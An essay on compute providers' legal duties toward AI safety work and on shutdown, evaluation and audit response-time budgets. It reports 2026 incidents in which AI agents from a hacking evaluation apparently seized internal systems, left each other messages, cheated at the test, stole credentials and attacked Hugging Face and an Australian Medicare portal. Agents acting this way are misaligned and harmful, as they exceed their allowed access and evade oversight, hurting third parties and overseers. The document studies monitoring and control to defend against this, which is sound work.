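*Trinko* is a good argument for writing a specific duty into law instead of relying on antitrust. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has drafted such a law for cloud companies, partly modelled on the rules Congress imposed on railways in 1887. His sample bill would forbid a provider to discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. It would also bar a provider from favouring its own affiliates when machines are scarce, or using private information about customers' computing for unrelated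 business decisions. Providers would have to publish their policies on refusing service and on priority.

An injured customer could sue for three times its losses and ask for an emergency court order to prevent a threatened loss. Both remedies would be much stronger than the credits in a standard cloud contract.

The bill would go further and make cloud companies give up their AI models within 12 months. Amazon, for example, could no longer own both AWS and a model that competes with its customers' models. Separation would remove the clearest motive for delaying a rival's evaluation, but it would not prevent delays caused by faults, shortages or a provider's fear of liability. It is also by far the hardest part of the plan to pass.

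The non-discrimination rule is weak protection for safety work because it covers unequal treatment of users, not of jobs. It would plainly apply if a provider delayed Anthropic's evaluation while running an identical one for its own model. But a provider that put all customers' evaluations behind all paying traffic would be treating customers alike, even though safety work would come last. To protect that work, a law would also have to forbid worse treatment based on a job's purpose.

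The table sets out how each law or proposal answers the questions that matter to a developer whose safety work is late.

| Law or proposal | Must a compute provider run a safety job? | Does it forbid unequal treatment? | Who has the main duties? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | Developer | In force, high-risk rules postponed |
| EU Data Act | No, but it must keep the service running during a switch | No general rule | Compute provider | In force |
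| DORA | Only as a financial firm's contract requires | No | Financial firm and its suppliers | In force |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | Developer | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No sign of such a duty | No sign of such a rule | Developer | Listed as a state statute in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | No, but it may have to stop a suspended model | No | Developer | In committee |
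| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No | Company that operates and sells the model | In committee |
| California SB 1047 | No, but it had to be able to shut customers down | In price and access, as first introduced | Developer and cluster operator | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Defense Production Act | Only if the government gives the job priority | No, it creates priorities | Any company that receives a rated order | Depends on renewal by Congress |
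| Competition law | Rarely | Only for dominant companies | Dominant company | In force |
| Ramzanali's sample bill | No, but it can't refuse one customer what it gives a similar one | Yes | Compute provider | Proposal only |

### A duty to run jobs and a power to stop them

Some people who worry about dangerous AI want compute providers to interfere more. SB 1047 and the enforcer role that Heim and colleagues describe both depend on a provider being able to stop a customer's model. A strict duty to run every safety job would make it harder for the provider to do that, for example when a model breaks out of a hacking evaluation.

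A duty not to discriminate fits much better with a power to stop jobs. It requires the provider to apply the same rules to everyone, but doesn't guarantee that any customer's job will run. If a provider disconnects a rival's agent for attacking other customers' machines, it has to disconnect its own agent for doing the same. Ramzanali describes the duty as covering "lawful and reasonable use", which would allow emergency stops. His sample bill omits those words, so a provider that stopped a dangerous job would have to argue that the customer was no longer "similarly situated" to the others. A legislature that wanted both the duty and the power to stop jobs would do better to include an explicit exception for emergency stops.

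The exception also has to depend on something a provider can observe. A law requiring providers to stop "dangerous models" would push them to inspect customers' code and data. Lu thinks this could make them agents of the government for constitutional purposes if they had no reason of their own to look. Providers can recognise an attack on other machines, a verified request from the developer or an official order without reading a customer's data. A rule could let them stop a job only in those cases, and require them to preserve the job's data and tell a regulator at once.

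Most of this could also go into a contract, but a statute would bind providers that refuse such clauses. It could also protect a provider from lawsuits when it stops a job in good faith, giving it less reason to block risky evaluations in advance. A regulator would also see how a provider treats all its customers' jobs and its own. Suppose a provider interrupts 9 of a competitor's 30 hacking tests but only 1 of 30 comparable tests of its own models. If every test had the same chance of interruption, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. The regulator would have good reason to ask for the provider's internal messages.

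A single well-timed stop, such as one just before a rival's release, wouldn't show up in statistics, so the law would need to require the same quick review as a contract's emergency exception.

Shutdown commands raise no such conflict, because when a developer asks its host to stop the developer's own model, a duty to carry out the customer's job and a power to stop dangerous jobs lead to the same action. Congress could add to the Kill Switch Act a requirement that hosts carry out a customer's verified stop command within a few minutes or pay a fine. The host would need to confirm who sent the command, but it wouldn't have to judge whether the model was dangerous or give any customer priority for scarce machines.

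## How long a developer has to act

AI law sets compute providers no deadlines for safety work, so a developer has to work out for itself how long it can afford to wait. It acts in time only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the alternative ≤ response window

The response window runs from the start of a delay, whether or not anybody knows about it, to when the developer can no longer prevent the harm or meet the deadline. A provider that gives 90 days' notice before ending a contract leaves the developer time for almost any alternative, so the difficult cases are delays without warning.

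### Estimating each term

How long a developer takes to notice a problem depends mostly on whether it has set an alarm. If it starts a timer with each job, and the timer sounds unless the job reports back, noticing takes the timer's limit plus however long somebody takes to see the alarm. The timer has to run outside the provider's systems, or the same fault could stop it too. Without a timer, even an obvious failure can take a while to recognise, as it did during Google's June 2025 outage, when Ventrata took 38 minutes.

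Deciding starts when somebody sees the alarm and ends when a person with authority orders the alternative. Finding that person may take much of the time, so a time measured on a weekday afternoon is a poor guide to how long deciding would take at 3 a.m. on a public holiday.

The time needed to carry out the alternative includes the wait for an outside monitor to confirm the result. A developer that stops counting when it sends the command will underestimate this time, especially if the command fails.

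How long a developer has to respond to a delayed evaluation or audit depends on when the work is due. When a shutdown is delayed, the developer has to guess how quickly the model could do serious damage. It should assume a short time, because it will probably find out that it allowed too much only after the damage has happened.

Averages are misleading for all of these terms. Suppose staff notice a failed shutdown after 5 minutes in nine cases out of ten and after an hour in the tenth, for an average of 10.5 minutes. If deciding what to do always takes 5 minutes and carrying out the alternative always takes 11.5, the whole response averages 27 minutes. That fits inside a 30-minute window, but one response in ten takes 76.5 minutes and fails.

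The developer should time the whole response from start to finish as well as its parts, because planning for slow cases one term at a time isn't quite enough. If each of the three terms has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its allowance, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. To keep that risk at 5%, each term could overrun only about 1.7% of the time. In practice the overruns aren't independent, because a single outage can delay the alarm, lock staff out of their accounts and slow the alternative.

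### A shutdown budget

Suppose an agent could cause irreversible harm 30 minutes after the developer sends a stop command that never arrives. All the times here are assumed, including the 11.5 minutes that a ten-minute permission can take to stop a model.

| Step | Time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for confirmation that the model has stopped | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| See the alarm and decide to stop renewing permissions | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
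| Wait for the last permission to expire and the program to end | Up to 11.5 minutes | 21.5 minutes |

That leaves 8.5 minutes for an outside monitor to confirm the stop and for anything that goes wrong.

If the other times stay the same but the engineer on duty needs an hour to get an executive's approval, the model may run for 76.5 minutes, which is 46.5 minutes too long. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 279 actions after the harm became possible. To fit the window, the decision can take at most 30 − 5 − 11.5 = 13.5 minutes, and few companies could reliably reach an executive, explain the problem and get an answer that quickly at night.

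The developer can also save time if it stops renewing permissions when it sends the ordinary stop command. The model should then stop within 11.5 minutes even if the command never arrives, without anyone making a further decision. This is better when the permission covers only the model that has to stop. Waiting to end renewals makes sense mainly when letting the permission expire would also stop other work, for example because one permission covers a large group of machines.

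### Authority granted in advance

A developer can avoid the hour of waiting by settling in advance who may order a stop. The December 2025 version of METR's comparison of 12 developers' safety policies found that nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. Such conditions help staff recognise when a stop is necessary, but the engineer on duty also has to know that she may order one without asking.

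A written grant of authority should name a role that somebody fills at every hour, list the models and machines that person may stop, and protect anyone who stops a model in good faith and turns out to be wrong. If a company insists on involving executives, the chance of a quick decision depends heavily on how many of them must answer. Suppose each of three executives has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others. The chance that all three answer in that time is 51%, while the chance that at least one does is 99%.

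Junior staff who can stop a model will sometimes do so unnecessarily. But if a mistaken stop costs $50,000 in lost work and a late one causes $10 million of harm, stopping is cheaper whenever the alarm has more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. These figures suit an experimental agent. Where a stop could hurt people, as with a model that hospital staff rely on, the developer might require two people on duty to agree, or allow one person to cut off the model's riskier tools but not the whole service. Restarting is seldom as urgent, so the developer can require senior approval for it.

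### An evaluation budget

Suppose a release decision is due in 120 hours, and the developer has just submitted an evaluation that needs 5,000 processor-hours. If the main provider doesn't run it, the developer can use 64 standby processors, which need 78 hours. Copying the model, setting up the tests and checking that they work takes another 8.5 hours. The developer must therefore begin the switch within

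120 − 78 − 8.5 = 33.5 hours

and that has to cover both noticing and deciding.

A statistical test for selective delay takes too long to meet this limit. The 63-job comparison takes just over five days, and even the 32-pair version takes more than 60 hours. The test is useful for choosing a provider or building a legal case over several months, but to handle a late evaluation, the developer needs to set a maximum queue time and act once it passes, whatever caused the delay.

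The developer might set that limit at 12 hours and allow 4 hours to decide, which leaves 17.5 hours to spare. It also needs a limit for a job that starts on time but runs too slowly. The evaluation should take about 10 hours on the main provider's 512 processors, so a second alarm could go off if it hasn't finished after 24 hours. With 4 hours to decide, the switch would begin at hour 28, still before the deadline for switching.

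Low limits will cause false alarms, but at a hypothetical $3 per processor-hour, an unnecessary standby run costs only $15,000. The developer should also leave the original job in the queue. If that job starts at hour 40 on all 512 processors, it will finish at about hour 50, two days or more before the standby run.

Changing only the number of standby processors shows how much time to notice a developer can buy.

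| Standby processors | Length of standby run | Latest time to begin the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 156 hours | Never early enough |
| 64 | 78 hours | 33.5 hours |
| 128 | 39 hours | 72.5 hours |
| 512 | 10 hours | 101.5 hours |

With 32 processors, the standby run misses the deadline even if the developer starts it immediately. Doubling the block from 64 to 128 processors gives the developer 39 more hours to act, which probably helps more than any improvement to the alarm.

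### An audit budget

California's SB 53 and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act both give a developer 15 days to report a serious incident. If the developer wants an outside reviewer to repeat a test and examine the records before it files the report, the reviewer has to finish within those 15 days.

1. Lawyers need two days to check and file the report, so the reviewer must finish by day 13.
2. The reviewer needs six days to analyse the records and results, so the repeated test must finish by day 7.
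3. Setting up and repeating the test on 64 standby processors takes 86.5 hours, or nearly four days, so it must start by day 3.

The reviewer therefore needs the records within three days. If the developer requests them from the provider on the first day with a 24-hour limit, and the provider misses it, the developer has two days left to give the reviewer its own outside copy. If the developer has no copy and the records arrive after ten days, the report would be ready on day 22, a week late. The reviewer could save a few days by reading records while the test runs, but not a week.

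The six days are an assumption, though one real review took about that long. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total to study how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's text. The original plan was two days, a third of the time the work took. OpenAI invited the team back twice, partly to address gaps in the data, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report.

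METR estimates that the review used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's public prices. The team had a few days to get through roughly 1,300 long transcripts and relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read them. An audit of this kind needs a lot of computing, so a provider could delay it by slowing the models.

The full process took 37 days, far longer than 15. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July 2026, and its 37-page account and the 91-page outside analysis both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

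A developer shouldn't wait for the audit before filing its legal report. The RAISE Act's 72 hours would be too short even for the repeated test alone. SB 53 requires a short description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies, which the developer can usually write from records it already holds. If the reviewer later finds something new, the developer can correct the report.

### How long responses took in 2026

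Two incidents at OpenAI provide real response times to compare with these budgets. In both, OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing, which comes before any stop command. Neither was a case of selective delay, and OpenAI does not blame a compute provider for the slow response in its account.

The Hugging Face attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, because agents were scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving one another messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

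The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI switched it off the next day, after finding that the agents had taken administrator control of it. Incident response leaders didn't grasp the importance of the messages, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI's agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. At that point, OpenAI still didn't know its agents were responsible. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected.

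OpenAI learned what had happened almost by accident when, on 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found while investigating a different alarm. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

The best available comparison for the shutdown budget is a different alarm, which sounded at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. By 14:43 the agents had stolen credentials and read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from an OpenAI cloud service. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours 34 minutes after the alarm. A response that took 21.5 minutes from the alarm would have come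 before the agents read the secrets or took control of the machine.

Confirming that everything had stopped took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. A monitor that covers only listed copies will miss unlisted ones, so the developer needs to compare its list with an independent count of what is running.

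The other incident took even longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by that delay, and that an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

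The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for a day and a half. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An urgent message to a compute provider could also sit unread, so the developer should count it as delivered only when a named person acknowledges it.

| What happened | Main cause of the wait | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm on 27 June to OpenAI switching off Artifactory | Deciding | 8 days |
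| First command on a Hugging Face server to OpenAI finding the link | Noticing | 9 days |
| Alarm on 19 July to the first stopped runs | Investigating and deciding | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First stopped runs to shutdown of the last version found | Carrying out and confirming | 10 days |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's internal record | Noticing | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | Deciding or carrying out | At least 29 days |
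| OpenAI's email to somebody reading it | Noticing, by the agency | 35.5 hours |

In the Medicare case, noticing the incident took longer than any other step. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI noticed too late to respond while the attack was happening. But the table is a poor guide to how long responses normally take. It covers only two incidents at one company, and both became public because they went badly.

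The incidents also give some idea of how long a developer has to act. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood employee on the review team, wrote in a summary that the agents had found a general way to cheat at ExploitGym within four hours. Hundreds of agents were using a method for extracting files from Hugging Face within hours of one agent discovering it. A 30-minute window is shorter than these cases required, but later models will probably be faster.

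### OpenAI's new limits

OpenAI now uses software to look for signs of misbehaviour in its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most serious alarms page staff at any hour, and those staff are allowed to end the experiment themselves. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

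The rule about doubtful alarms may be the most valuable of these changes. On 27 June the on-call staff investigated the warning but judged that the run could continue, so greater authority alone might not have helped. Requiring a pause unless staff can clear the alarm could well have stopped that run two weeks before the attack. OpenAI might still have resumed testing too early, as it did on 7 July.

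If notification and the decision each took the full half-hour, an hour would pass before anyone stopped the model. Waiting another 11.5 minutes for a permission to expire would bring the total to 71.5 minutes. That is far better than 5 hours 34 minutes and would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, but an agent that could do irreversible harm in 30 minutes would have more than twice the time it needed. For such an agent, the automatic shutdown matters more than paging someone.

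OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood didn't check that claim. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes, according to Greenblatt.

### Alarm limits and drills

A developer can find the highest safe alarm limit by taking the response window and subtracting the slow-case times for deciding on a response and carrying it out. It should then set the alarm below that limit. In the shutdown example, the highest safe limit is 13.5 minutes and the chosen limit is 5 minutes. The table applies the same method to all three kinds of work, using the assumed figures.

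| Workload | Alarm limit | Who may act alone | Alternative | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command | No confirmed stop after 5 minutes | Engineer on duty | Stop renewing permissions, revoke the agent's credentials and telephone the provider | An outside monitor finds no activity, and an independent count finds no unlisted copies |
| Safety evaluation | Not started after 12 hours, or not finished after 24 | Evaluation manager on duty | Start the standby run and leave the original job in the queue | The standby machines report that they have started, and sample answers match |
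| Audit job | Records missing 24 hours after the request | Head of audit or a named deputy | Release the outside copy and repeat the test on standby machines | The reviewer checks the records' fingerprints and acknowledges receipt |

If the named person doesn't acknowledge an alarm within a few minutes, the alarm should go to a deputy. If the alarm concerns a shutdown and the deputy doesn't answer either, software should stop renewing permissions. The extra wait has to fit within the five minutes allowed for deciding.

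Drills show whether these limits are realistic. For a shutdown drill, the organiser starts a harmless model at a randomly chosen hour, blocks the normal stop command without telling the engineer on duty, and records six times on a clock outside the provider:

1. The organiser sends the command that will fail.
2. The alarm sounds.
3. The engineer acknowledges it.
4. The engineer orders the alternative.
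5. The model stops.
6. The outside monitor confirms the stop.

Suppose the alarm sounds after 5 minutes, the engineer acknowledges it at 11 and orders the alternative at 13, the model stops at 23, and the monitor confirms this at 26. The developer has met its 30-minute limit with four minutes to spare. But the decision took eight minutes instead of the planned five, and six of those were spent reaching the engineer, so a better paging system would help more than faster permission.

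A few drills a year are enough to find problems like this, but too few to estimate reliably how often a response will be late. Four successful drills in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, while a year of successful weekly drills lowers that limit to about 6%. Software can test every day whether permissions expire, with almost no effort, so the weekly drills can focus on testing the people.

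Drills for the other workloads can be smaller. The developer can move a tenth of an old evaluation to the standby machines, time the full transfer and setup, and multiply only the running time by ten. For an audit, it can ask the provider for one day's records from three months ago and give the reviewer the outside copy at the same time. If the provider takes four days to answer, the reviewer in a real audit should start from the outside copy instead of waiting for the alarm.
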